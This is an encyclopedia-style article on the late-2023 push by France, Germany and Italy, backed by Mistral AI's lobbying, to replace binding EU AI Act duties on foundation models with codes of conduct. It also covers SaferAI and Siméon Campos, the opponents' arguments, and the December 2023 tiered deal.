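# SaferAI, Siméon Campos and the 2023 attempt to exempt foundation models from binding rules in the EU AI Act

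## The AI Act, foundation models and the people in the dispute

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. In November 2023, as negotiations on its text neared their end, the governments of France, Germany and Italy asked the EU to drop the planned obligations on foundation models, the large models behind products such as chatbots, and to rely on codes of conduct with no sanctions at first. The deal reached in December 2023 instead placed binding duties on every developer of such models and stricter ones on the developers of the most capable, although the duties for most developers were much lighter than those the European Parliament had voted for. SaferAI, a French non-profit then less than a year old, and its founder Siméon Campos opposed the three governments.

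### Models and applications

A foundation model is an AI model that its developer trains on very broad data and that people can then adapt to many tasks. One example is GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI. During training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. GPT-4 can summarise a contract or explain volcanoes to a child, though OpenAI did not have to plan for either task.

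ChatGPT is an application, available as a website and an app, in which people type to a model and read its answers. OpenAI launched it in November 2022 with the model GPT-3.5 and added GPT-4 for paying users in March 2023. OpenAI also sells other companies access to its models for their own applications, so the same model may help one person plan dinner and help an employer rank job applicants. Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe (2023), in *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l'intelligence artificielle*, an op-ed in *Le Monde* that they signed with eleven other AI specialists, describe two phases of work. First, a developer builds the model, which takes very large amounts of data and computing power. Then the same company or another builds the model into a system, either a general one like ChatGPT or one for a single industry, with that industry's data added. Much of the 2023 dispute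 was about which of these companies the law should cover.

### A law built around uses

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its proposal for the Act in April 2021. It sorted AI by what people use it for. It would ban a few uses and put strict requirements on providers of AI for high-risk uses, such as law enforcement, who would have to assess and reduce risks. Certain low-risk uses would face only transparency requirements. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the law's history, cites the Commission's estimate that high-risk applications would make up no more than 5 to 15% of all AI applications, a figure meant to calm critics who feared heavy rules on a young market.

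A model with no fixed use had no obvious place in this scheme. Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use, so the company that built the employer's software would have to show that the software's data were sound and its risks under control. But if the software runs on another company's foundation model, the company that built the software did not choose most of the data and cannot look at them. The model's supplier only had to "cooperate, as appropriate". The Commission assumed that companies would get the information they needed from their suppliers. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, it mostly had narrow models in mind, which developers train for one task such as classifying images. The assumption was reasonable for those models, but it is harder to believe when a few very large developers supply many small customers.

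In 2023 the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, published a report signed by more than 50 experts and institutions. According to TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*, the institute argued that developers may violate people's privacy while collecting training data, and that rules on applications come too late to prevent this. That autumn, the three governments and the French company Mistral AI pressed the opposing view, that the law should regulate how people use a model rather than the model itself.

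### From the French draft to the Parliament's vote

The member states, which negotiate EU laws in the Council of the EU, noticed the gap well before ChatGPT was released. A different country chairs the Council every six months and drafts its compromise texts. Slovenia chaired the Council in late 2021 and proposed to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act. France, the next chair, proposed in May 2022 to include it.

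The French draft covered "general purpose AI systems", which the Council of the EU (2022) document described as systems that their providers intended to perform generally applicable functions, such as recognising images or speech, in many contexts. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) notes that the new articles covered those systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems" and gave their providers only some of the duties. This was narrower than TIME's description of the draft as a plan to regulate foundation models regardless of how people use them, with requirements for their training data. In practice the difference is probably small. A system that can do nearly anything can also do something high-risk, so a model like GPT-4 would likely have come under the rules before anyone used it that way.

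Providers would have had to document their systems, meet the standards that applied to makers of more specific AI, and pass information to the companies building on their work. Lilian Edwards, who wrote a report on the Act for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told the New Statesman that this was "a big improvement" on the Slovenian text, though not perfect. The French presidency was therefore the first to bring such models into the Act, eighteen months before France asked for them to be exempted. But a presidency drafts for all the member states, so its text is weak evidence of what its own government wants.

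The Council settled its position under the next chair, the Czech Republic. Some high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, but not directly, and the Council postponed deciding how. According to the Council of the EU's press release *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), the Commission would specify this in a later implementing act, a form of secondary legislation, after a consultation and a detailed impact assessment. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* interprets the delay as a way to avoid a clash between governments whose views were diverging. It also points to a large loophole, since a developer could escape the duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service.

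The member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the text on 18 November 2022 (Council of the EU, 2022). OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and ministers adopted the Council's position on 6 December. By January more than 100 million people had used ChatGPT, and the Council was heading into negotiations with a position on general-purpose AI that its members had worked out before ChatGPT was released.

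The European Parliament was slower, which turned out to be useful, since its members could take the new models into account. On 14 June 2023 they adopted their version by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, its official summary, records. Here the term "foundation model" entered the draft law. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) quotes the definition: a model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A new Article 28b set out what the developer of any such model had to do before releasing it in the EU. In the text that the European Parliament adopted, the developer had to:

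- identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, before and throughout development, and document the risks that it could not remove;
- use only datasets under proper data governance, which included checks on the suitability of sources and on bias;
- achieve "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability (how far people can understand why the model does what it does), corrigibility (how readily people can correct it), safety and cybersecurity, and assess them through extensive testing and methods such as evaluation with independent experts;
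- apply technical standards for saving energy and resources, once such standards existed, and make it possible to measure and log the model's consumption;
- write extensive technical documentation and clear instructions for companies building on the model, and keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years after release;
- run a quality management system to ensure and record compliance;
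- register the model in an EU database.

Developers whose models went into generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) also had to make sure people knew they were dealing with an AI system, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

Two features of Article 28b explain much of the later dispute. It had no size threshold, so a start-up's first foundation model had to meet the same requirements as GPT-4. It also covered models released under free and open-source licences, although the Parliament exempted other open-source components. According to a Council of the EU paper comparing the two positions, the Council wanted rules for general-purpose systems that could end up in high-risk ones, with the details left to the Commission. The Parliament wanted the law itself to set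 requirements for the models, even before anyone built them into a system.

Bengio and colleagues call the list a minimum of common-sense rules that most advanced industries already follow. KEI's *New EU AI legislation*, from a non-profit that works on intellectual property, reports that some industry representatives thought the requirements on training data "technically infeasible", because developers gather text from so much of the internet that they may be unable to say which works they used. Both views had some merit. Documentation and quality management are routine in aviation or medicine, but interpretability was harder to achieve. Bengio and colleagues themselves write that not even the designers of foundation models understand precisely how they work, and the phrase "appropriate levels" left open how much understanding would be enough. The Parliament also put these duties under the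 part of the Act on high-risk uses, where, as *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* observes, they did not fit well.

### The trilogue and the election calendar

After the Parliament and the Council have each adopted a position, their negotiators meet with the Commission to agree on one text, in closed meetings called trilogues. The Commission is supposed to mediate impartially. The Parliament and the Council must then formally approve any deal.

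Negotiators had little time left to finish the AI Act. Europeans were due to elect a new Parliament in June 2024, and the old one had to hold its final vote on the law before it dissolved. TIME reported an unofficial deadline of February 2024, with a possible delay until early 2025 if negotiators missed it. Spain's presidency of the Council ended in December 2023, and policymakers in Brussels hoped to reach a deal at a meeting on 6 December. When France, Germany and Italy, three of the largest member states, objected in November, only weeks remained to resolve the dispute. They could also threaten to block the law, since the Council's voting rules required only one more government to join them.

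### SaferAI, Siméon Campos and Mistral AI

Campos founded SaferAI in 2023. Foresight Institute's *Simeon Campos*, a biography that appears to date from about that year, describes the organisation's purpose as developing "the infrastructure for general-purpose AI auditing and risk management". In *The EU Code of Practice*, a later talk, Campos (2025) explains risk management as a cycle in which developers identify the ways a system could cause harm, analyse each one, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if it is not, reduce it and start again. He points out that the chemical, aviation and nuclear power industries have arrived at much the same steps. The first duty on the Parliament's list is close to this process, so whether Article 28b survived was directly relevant to SaferAI's work.

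Before SaferAI, Campos spent a year in 2021 at a start-up working on large language models and co-founded EffiSciences. This French non-profit began in January 2022 and tries to direct scientific research towards pressing global problems. AI safety was one of its three topics. *Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit*, which Dana, Ségerie and Berthet wrote with help from Campos, reports that the group reached about 700 students in one year through university courses, talks, hackathons and a ten-day residential course called Machine Learning for Good, and that 30 of them were already moving towards careers in AI safety. In mid-2023 EffiSciences had four employees and about twenty volunteers.

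Campos also worked on technical standards. According to his Foresight Institute biography, he was involved in ISO/IEC, the international standards bodies, and CEN-CENELEC, their European counterparts, with a focus on risk management for large language models. This work matters for the AI Act because the law states many duties in broad terms, and standards bodies then write the technical detail. If a company follows an official European standard, regulators presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the law. Each technical expert in these bodies helps draft the standards alongside many others, including experts from industry, and has no power to impose a text.

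In autumn 2023, SaferAI was still a new organisation. Its founder, Siméon Campos, worked on standards and had begun to write and speak in public. His OECD profile page lists an article of 5 July 2023, "Basic safety requirements for AI risk management", whose summary calls for "unprecedented safety measures" in developing the most advanced systems. The article appeared on an OECD site with a notice that the views were not the OECD's.

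SaferAI is better known for what it did after the dispute. Its ratings of how well AI companies manage risk appear in SCAI's *Siméon Campos* (2025), a biography from a Singapore conference on AI, but not in early biographies of him. It joined a consortium around the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, and on a recruitment page that mentions the consortium, it still describes itself as "at an early stage". Also after the dispute, assessors on Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, praised SaferAI's rapid rise but described many of its staff, including Campos, as junior. They added that he was living on other grants and drew no salary. SaferAI had told them that its money came from several institutional and private funders in the AI safety field, without giving a full public list. Campos has since moved on to other research, according to his online profile as simeon_c.

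Mistral AI is a Paris company that develops language models. Arthur Mensch and two other researchers founded it in April 2023, and by that autumn it was France's main hope for a domestic rival to OpenAI. Cédric O, a former secretary of state for the digital economy under President Emmanuel Macron, was a part-owner of the company and advised it.

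## France, Germany, Italy and Mistral argue for self-regulation

### From the October trilogue to the breakdown of 10 November

By October 2023 the negotiators had moved from the Parliament's idea of one set of duties for every foundation model to discussing a tiered approach, with light duties for most models and stricter ones for the most capable. TIME reported that the Commission had suggested tiers because governments in the Council thought the Parliament's rules too broad. The Spanish presidency prepared a three-tier version for the trilogue of 24 October. All foundation models would face transparency requirements. "Very capable" ones, which the presidency wanted to identify by training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), would also undergo testing by approved outsiders. A third tier would cover general-purpose systems with very large numbers of users.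 This outline comes from the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement that the German developer Aleph Alpha and other companies joined on the day of the meeting.

Afterwards a deal seemed close. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) describes agreement on tiers as apparently "on the cards". But Gulf News reported that the plan was preliminary and not yet in a written draft. The presidency's chronology, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), records that the negotiators explored compromises on foundation models that day and agreed on none. France and Germany therefore did not break a deal in November, though the Parliament's side had some reason to expect one.

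On 5 November the presidency circulated a draft that would require all developers to document what their models could and could not do and to show that they complied with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess their systemic risks and submit to audits. The negotiators still disagreed about who should define "most powerful". According to Taylor Wessing, the Council wanted the Commission to do it within 18 months of the Act taking effect, while the Parliament wanted the criteria in the law itself. *EU AI Act update* (2023), by another law firm, DLA Piper, lists the possible criteria: the amount of training data, the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal numbers), computing resources and scores on standard tests. Mangin reported in *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* that the presidency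 also proposed to drop the exemptions for open-source models. That mattered to Mistral, which had released its first model for anyone to use and modify.

The argument then shifted from how to design the tiers to whether the Act should cover foundation models at all. On 9 November, some governments opposed any rules for these models at a meeting of the Council working party where national officials discuss telecoms and digital law. Talks with the Parliament broke down the next day, and the Parliament's representatives reportedly left two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) describes France as the source of the opposition, supported by Germany and Italy.

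In late October the economy ministers of France, Germany and Italy met in Rome and promised in a press release to reduce "unnecessary administrative burdens on Companies", a phrase that reappeared in their joint paper three weeks later. At the AI Safety Summit in Britain at the start of November, the French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, said that "before regulating, we must innovate". He named Mistral as a promising company and suggested that the Act should regulate uses of AI instead of the underlying models. Members of the European Parliament objected. On 14 November Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member, told TIME that the Council seemed to want almost no rules for smaller models and perhaps transparency requirements for bigger ones, which she called "an absolute no go".

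### What the three governments proposed

On Saturday 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a non-paper, or informal negotiating document. They argued that the risks of AI lie in its applications and not in the technology. They accepted rules for general-purpose AI systems, but for the foundation models inside those systems they rejected "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which could follow principles that the G7 countries had developed. Under this proposal, Meyer wrote in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (2023), the Act would cover ChatGPT but not GPT-4.

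For each foundation model, developers would have to publish a model card, which describes how the model works, what it can do and where it fails. The governments said the card could include, for example, the number of parameters, the intended use and likely limitations, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses. The contents would follow "best practices within the developers community", so the companies would have had a large say in what they had to disclose.

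Oversight would be looser, with an AI governance body that "could" help to write guidelines and "could" check the model cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority should publish suspected violations. Bad publicity would be the only penalty at first.

Under the governments' proposal, a sanction system "could" be set up only after an observation period, and only if developers had repeatedly breached the transparency requirements and failed to correct the breaches after others reported them. Officials would first have to analyse the failures and carry out an impact assessment. The governments did not say how long the observation period should last.

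Critics called this an exemption. The word is accurate for enforceable duties, since no developer would have faced a fine when the Act took effect. It is also fairly accurate for safety, because the Parliament wanted developers to identify and reduce risks, while the non-paper would only have required them to describe the model. A developer that honestly reported weak test results and released the model anyway would arguably have complied. But the governments did propose some oversight of foundation models, and companies that built products on them would still have had to follow the Act.

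It is less clear how mandatory the codes would have been. France, Germany and Italy wrote that model cards were the mandatory element for each foundation model. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, which relies on a Reuters report, describes voluntary rules that would bind companies once they signed up. If The Decoder's description is right, a developer could have avoided the duties by not signing, and it would be hard to dispute calling the proposal an "exemption".

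### The Commission's compromise

The Commission circulated its own text on 19 November. It replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", which the final Act uses for much the same thing. It also adopted the governments' ideas that every developer would keep technical documentation in the form of model cards and that codes of practice would spell out how to meet the requirements. But the Commission kept the tiers that the three governments had rejected. Models that posed a systemic risk, which it proposed to measure at first by computing power, would face extra obligations.

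TIME, which saw the proposal, described these extra obligations as a non-binding code of conduct for the most powerful models, and Taylor Wessing found no mention of sanctions. But the Commission had put the documentation duty in the law itself, which gave the Parliament a provision it could expand.

On 21 November the member states' officials discussed foundation models in their working party, and members of the Parliament met the Commission and the presidency. A Parliament official had told Euractiv that the non-paper was "a declaration of war". The meeting produced no formal agreement, but two officials who attended told TIME they expected further talks to centre on the Commission's text. Three days later the Parliament's negotiators set out their terms in a working document. According to DLA Piper, they could accept codes of practice only as a complement to transparency requirements for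 all foundation models, and they wanted smaller companies, civil society and academics to draft the codes.

By 28 November the presidency had merged these positions into a new draft. In a note to the member states' ambassadors, published by the Council of the EU, it conceded that the draft contained "only very limited obligations". Every developer would have to evaluate its models, document them and publish a summary of the training content. A stricter tier would cover models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the final Act, or had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Their developers would also have to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The presidency asked governments whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models that posed no systemic risk.

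The non-paper had proposed codes in place of legal duties. The presidency's draft instead let a developer follow an approved code to show that it met its legal duties. A developer that did not follow one had to satisfy the Commission in some other way. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that France, Germany and Italy had still not accepted the presidency's approach when the ambassadors prepared to meet on 1 December.

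### Mistral's case

Mistral made the same distinction between models and their uses. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, compared foundation models with C, a programming language used for decades to write operating systems and sometimes malware. "We don't regulate the C language because one can use it to develop malware," he wrote in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on 16 November. Mensch argued that governments instead ban malware and strengthen networks. He described language models as a more abstract tool than C for programming computers, and saw nothing in their behaviour that justified regulating them differently.

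This argument is serious because the harm a model can do depends heavily on what people use it for. A regulator examining a medical product can ask who might be hurt and how badly, but one examining only the model has to guess at thousands of uses and may put heavy duties on a developer whose customers do nothing dangerous.

Cédric O, the former minister who advised Mistral, made the same case under oath in May 2026 to a parliamentary inquiry into France's dependence on foreign technology (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Cédric O*, 2026). He said that no law regulates hammers, only hitting people with them. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, replied that a hammer does not decide where to strike. He also objected that a compute threshold treats a model the same way whether a weather service uses it to study clouds or a company uses it to offer cat videos.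 He would accept strong duties for risky fields, or for companies with very many users.

Mensch's other main argument was about competition. He told TIME that rules on applications were, in Europe, "the only way to prevent US regulatory capture", meaning large American companies bending the rules to their own advantage. At his own hearing, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Arthur Mensch* (2026), he said that each new rule adds a cost that only solid companies can absorb. Companies then need lobbyists to get the rule applied in their favour, he said, and the Americans have many more of them in Brussels. By 2026 Mistral had five people working on compliance, out of about 1,000 staff. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, a campaign group's study of lobbying on the Act, puts Mistral's staff in 2023 at eighteen, so a compliance team of five would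 have been more than a quarter of the company.

The cost argument is strong against the Parliament's text, which had no size threshold, but weaker against the tiered approach, because the stricter tier would have applied mainly to large non-European developers. O replied in 2026 that powerful models will become easier to train, so small companies will reach the threshold too. The American companies' lobbying also counts against the idea that rules on models would protect them. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", and Google asked negotiators in October to reject the tier for advanced models. Microsoft was by then willing to accept rules, but only for the most capable models.

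Both arguments reflected a concern that if only American companies built the models, European businesses and governments would have to buy from them. O warned in October 2023 that the Act could "kill" Mistral, and wrote that the Act's provisions on foundation models would in effect prohibit European ones. Robert Habeck, the German economy minister, made the point more mildly: "If Europe has the best regulation but no European companies, we haven't won much."

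Mistral survived, and Mensch told the deputies in 2026 that investors valued it at €12 billion. O answered a similar point by saying that Mistral was older than the Act and had already raised several hundred million euros, and that the better question was whether anyone could found such a company now. His answer is fair, but it makes his original warning much harder to test. Mensch had softened by March 2025, when he called the regulation "workable" (Bertuzzi, *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*, 2025). Four months later, Mistral signed an open letter asking the Commission to pause the Act for two years (MLex, *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act*, 2025).

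Aleph Alpha publicly took a similar position. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said on a panel with Habeck in October 2023 that "foundational technology" needed no regulation at all. The statement his company joined that month was more accommodating. In it, the European AI Forum and the companies rejected the compute threshold, because the number of operations is a poor indicator of a model's risk, but did not oppose tiers as such. They proposed documentation and internal red-teaming for all foundation models, plus regular outside testing and independent audits for developers that kept their models closed. The proposals for closed models went well beyond what the German government asked for a few weeks later.

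### Cédric O, Microsoft and the question of influence

O was Mistral's closest link to the French government. He advised the president and the prime minister on the digital economy from 2017 to 2019 and was then secretary of state until May 2022. At his 2026 hearing, the chair described him as a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral from April 2023, through his consulting company, and as its public-affairs adviser until February 2024. From September 2023, he and Mensch sat with representatives of Google and Meta on a committee that advised the French government on generative AI.

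In June 2023, O initiated an open letter against the Parliament's text with René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus, and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, whose venture fund had invested in Mistral. More than 150 executives signed the letter, which warned of "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks" and of a widening productivity gap with the United States. In November, O argued on X with Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks. Meyer reported that Tegmark thought former officeholders should stay out of political activity related to their old portfolio.

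Mistral's talks with Microsoft came to light later, when the two companies announced a partnership in February 2024. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the investment talks had taken "some months of work". Bertuzzi (2024), in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, pointed out that the talks therefore overlapped with Mistral's campaign for looser rules, and that the news could revive suspicions that Mistral had served as a "Trojan horse" for Microsoft. The overlap makes Mistral's appeal to European independence less convincing, but it is not evidence that Microsoft directed the campaign. A young company that needed computing power and customers had ordinary reasons to talk to Microsoft.

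Taylor Wessing states that the three governments acted under pressure from national AI companies, but gives no details. The circumstantial case that Mistral changed the governments' position is quite strong: O had access, Le Maire cited Mistral by name, and the non-paper matched Mistral's public position on its central point. When the non-paper came out, Mensch told TIME he was happy to see regulators "now realising" that rules should target applications.

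The governments also had their own reasons. President Macron had announced €500 million for AI "champions" in June, and Germany was planning to almost double its public funding for AI research. Germany's representation in Brussels said that regulating the models "too much too early" would hold back innovation. Ministers investing this much in domestic AI might well have reached the same view without hearing from Mistral. Its lobbying probably helped, at least in Paris, but none of these facts shows that the company drafted the non-paper or that France would have acted differently without it.

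O's testimony to the Assemblée nationale inquiry does little to settle this. Chatelain suggested that O's position had shifted between his time in government and his time at Mistral, and O answered that it had not changed by "one iota". He added that the provisions he objected to had entered the text in September 2023. That is too late for the Parliament's duties for foundation models, which he had campaigned against in June, but it roughly fits the compute threshold that negotiators took up in the autumn. He also said he regretted the delay to the Act's rules for high-risk uses, including those involving children. His new company sells educational AI to parents, so he was favouring stricter rules for his own product.

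## What Campos and SaferAI said against the proposal

Web searches turn up no public statement by Siméon Campos or SaferAI about the three governments' proposal from October to December 2023. An ordinary search could have missed a post by Campos on X, an article on SaferAI's website or an interview he gave to the French press. Without a dated statement, it is impossible to say what he argued, to whom, or how publicly SaferAI opposed the proposal.

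The closest thing to a statement by Campos against the proposal is his OECD article of 5 July 2023, in which he called for "unprecedented safety measures" in developing the most advanced systems. He would probably have disliked a plan that mainly required developers to describe their models, but that is only an inference from his general views, and the article appeared four months before the non-paper. His talk on risk management is no better as evidence, because he gave it in August 2025.

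Fourteen AI specialists criticised the proposal in *Le Monde* on 27 November 2023. The newspaper's introduction names only Yoshua Bengio, Raja Chatila and Nicolas Miailhe and leaves the other eleven to a separate list, so the article itself does not show whether Campos signed. The same month, the Future of Life Institute's *Save the EU AI Act* (2023), a newsletter with more than 41,000 subscribers, gathered articles and polling in favour of regulating foundation models. It mentioned neither Campos nor SaferAI, but the institute called its list non-exhaustive and could easily have overlooked an organisation less than a year old.

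Other opponents published far more. The arguments that follow are theirs, and nothing shows that Campos made or endorsed them.

### Whether the risk lies in the model

In the statement Willison quoted, Mensch's case for Mistral started from the claim that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage". In *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023), the Future of Life Institute answered that companies such as OpenAI already charge for access to their models and treat them as products. It also rejected the comparison with a hammer, likening it to the slogan that guns don't kill people. The institute argued that people are part of the cause of any harm, but that restrictions on how a technology is developed and distributed can still limit the damage when it reaches people who would misuse it.

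The gun comparison shows that governments sometimes regulate a tool as well as its use, so Mensch could not assume that they regulate only the use. It does not show that a language model is dangerous enough to be treated the same way. To argue that models are that dangerous, the institute pointed to their ability to give people instructions for making malware or weapons, but it did not discuss how much those instructions would add to what people could already find elsewhere.

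Its argument about control is more convincing. A company that builds recruitment software on a biased model can correct some of the results, but not the training data. The institute argued that the developer's data and design choices affect every later application, and that a model cannot be tested for cybersecurity, interpretability and predictability at the application level alone. A flaw in one widely used model could also reach many products at once.

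Bengio and colleagues made a similar argument, based on the models' poor reliability. They warned that foundation models could produce false information and take unwanted actions, leading to a wave of disinformation, fraud and cybersecurity accidents. They supported the Parliament's text partly because, as they read it, independent experts would test the models before release and regularly afterwards.

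The three governments had conceded part of this. They wanted model cards to report the results of bias studies and red-teaming, which would make little sense if examining a model revealed nothing about its risks. Mensch was still right that the size of a harm depends on the use, which is a good reason to place duties on both model developers and companies building applications. The Future of Life Institute accepted that those companies would still have to reduce the risks of their own uses.

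### Codes without sanctions

Bengio and colleagues thought it very uncertain whether developers would follow a voluntary code, and argued that only regulation would constrain them enough. The Future of Life Institute cited X (formerly Twitter) as a precedent, because it had left the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation and the Commission had been powerless to stop it.

The precedent applies only if developers could also have left the new codes. France, Germany and Italy called their self-regulation mandatory but did not make clear what would have bound developers to it. The institute also wrote that codes offer "no clear means for detecting and remedying infringements", which was unfair to this proposal, because the non-paper included a way to report violations and a request that the authority publish suspected ones.

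But publicity is a weak penalty when customers have few other suppliers. The institute argued that users and companies building on the models would be unable to avoid the main developers' products, much as they cannot avoid the large online platforms, so a developer would have little reason to care about bad publicity. It may have understated how much choice customers had, since by late 2023 several companies were selling access to models and Mistral was giving its first one away. A bank or a ministry might also hesitate to buy from a company under public suspicion. Even so, a developer willing to accept the bad publicity would have faced no other penalty at first.

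The institute was equally dismissive of model cards. Google researchers had introduced them in 2019 and many developers already published them, so it thought that adding them to the Act would change nothing. It also objected that developers write the cards themselves, with no outside check, and that documenting a bias does not remove it. The Parliament's documentation would have covered much more, including:

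- the sources of the training data and the resources used in training;
- foreseeable risks and the measures taken against them;
- performance on standard tests;
- the member states in which the model was on the market.

"Nothing" was too strong, because a mandatory card would at least have applied to developers that preferred not to disclose information about their models. OpenAI, for instance, had declined to publish the size of GPT-4, one of the details the non-paper gave as an example. The objection about outside checks is harder to answer because the governments had left such checks optional.

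### Who would bear the costs

The governments presented their proposal as help for European companies. Many opponents replied that it would hurt them, because far more European companies use foundation models than build them.

Bengio and colleagues called it neither fair nor desirable to put nearly the whole regulatory burden on the companies that build applications. They were thinking of industries such as aircraft, cars, health and energy, where European manufacturers had succeeded over decades by making critical functions dependable. These manufacturers could end up solely responsible for the failings of a model someone else had made.

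The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future* also argued that the rules would fall mainly on everyday uses and smaller businesses, while the handful of large companies that develop foundation models would regulate themselves. According to the Future of Life Institute, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 small and medium-sized businesses, opposed the exemption too. The membership figure does not show how many of those businesses were building on foundation models or had a view on the matter.

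This is probably the opponents' best argument, because it relies on the governments' own test of what is good for European business. Developers can pass the cost of compliance on to their customers through higher prices, which limits the argument. But a developer can test a model once for everyone, which takes less work overall than having a thousand customers each repeat the tests with less access to the model.

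The governments' other worry was the cost to Europe's few developers. In *AI 38 Let's Make a Deal*, his weekly post of mid-November 2023, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz searched Mistral's objections for a specific requirement that would cause a problem and found none. He wrote that Mistral asked for the same freedom as the Americans it was trying to catch up with, yet objected to a tiered approach designed to burden American companies more. He also questioned why a company unable to meet even light duties should be free to train the most advanced models. French and German officials had been little more specific. According to a Euractiv report that Mowshowitz quoted, they faced an hour and a half of questions about their change of direction, and answered that tiers would be a "regulation in the regulation" and could endanger innovation and the Act's risk-based approach.

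Some opponents of the proposal also wanted to spare smaller developers. Daniel Privitera heads the KIRA centre, which works on AI risks. In an interview published on 24 November (Visser, *AI Act*, 2023), he argued that the strict rules should apply only to the strongest models. He thought letting American developers write their own rules would harm Europe.

Few companies would have been subject to those strict rules at first. In mid-December, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker wrote on Verfassungsblog (2023) that he believed only GPT-4, perhaps Google's Gemini and one or two other models had used more than 10^25 operations in training. The Spanish presidency's draft of late November set its compute threshold ten times higher, so possibly no model at the time would have crossed it. Mistral would at first have faced only the basic duties, unless it quickly gained thousands of business users.

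Cédric O's objection that smaller companies would reach the threshold later is fair. But Hacker noticed that developers were making smaller models more capable, giving Mistral's latest as an example, and this partly weakens the objection. A company that did this could stay under a compute threshold for longer, which would lower its costs but also leave some capable models outside the stricter rules.

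Bengio and colleagues went further and argued that regulation would help European developers, because compliance would be a label of trust and give them an advantage in Europe and abroad. They offered no evidence that customers would choose a model for this reason. Customers in industries that already buy certified parts might do so, but Mistral evidently did not expect the label to be worth the cost.

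### Lobbying and Europe's reputation

Several opponents blamed the companies. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that exempting these models would make the Act "the laughing-stock of the world", and urged lawmakers to resist Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the American technology giants. His institute's newsletter attributed the three governments' position to two years of lobbying by American companies, joined by French and German ones. In more restrained terms, Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, said that the governments must not undermine the law by "bowing to the tech industry's claims" that it would curb innovation (Amnesty International, 2023).

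People who followed AI policy disagreed about whose lobbying had mattered. Mowshowitz's post quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, who thought European policy had begun to change because of European start-ups. Ian Hogarth, who led the British government's AI safety work, replied that American start-ups and investors were lobbying the EU too. The Global Governance Institute's *Last minute national objections to the EU's AI Act are a mistake* allowed that France and Germany might just be posturing, as governments often do before a deal. None of these explanations shows whether the proposal was a good one. Mistral had an obvious interest in lighter rules, but that doesn't make its argument about models and uses any stronger or weaker.

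The newsletter also claimed that more than 80% of the Europeans polled disagreed with the three governments. It linked to a survey by YouGov and Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, but did not give the wording of the question. The figure is weak evidence about this dispute, because people who want strong regulation of AI in general may have no opinion on whether it should apply to models or to applications.

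Bengio and colleagues also argued that it would be a mistake for Europe to retreat just as China, Britain and the United States were beginning to act, and they cited the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed on 30 October. The Future of Life Institute feared that American rules would become the world's standard instead of Europe's. The comparison with the United States was reasonable in November 2023, but it depended on an order that the next president could revoke, as President Trump did in January 2025.

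## The December 2023 deal and how its rules were applied

### The deal and France's last objections

The negotiators missed their Wednesday deadline and reached a deal late on Friday 8 December 2023, after 37 hours of talks according to the European AI Forum's *EAIF welcomes Landmark Agreement on AI Act* (2023). Failure would have delayed the law until 2024, possibly until after the European elections, according to The Next Web's *Inside the EU's tentative deal on world-first AI regulation* (2023). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act* (2023) explains that the negotiators agreed on principles and left the full wording to later technical drafting, so people first reacted to summaries of an unfinished text.

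The deal kept the tiered approach that France, Germany and Italy had rejected. It also set a tougher compute threshold for the stricter tier than the Spanish presidency's late-November draft, which the three governments had refused to accept. The new threshold was 10^25 operations, ten times lower than in the draft.

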